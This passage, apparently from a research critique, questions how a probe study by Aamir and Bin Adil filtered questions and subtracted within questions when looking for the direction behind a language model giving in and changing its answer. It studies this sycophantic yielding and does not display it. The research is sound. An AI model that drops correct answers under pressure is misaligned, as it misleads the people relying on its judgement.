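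Finally, the filter may have removed the signal. Aamir and Bin Adil used only questions on which a model sometimes changed its answer and sometimes kept it, to stop the probe from detecting question difficulty. But a model may give in mainly because it is unsure of its answer, and if it is about equally unsure in every episode of a question, subtracting within questions would cancel that uncertainty. Fitting the direction on all the questions, then testing it among questions of similar difficulty, would show whether matching within questions had removed part of the signal.
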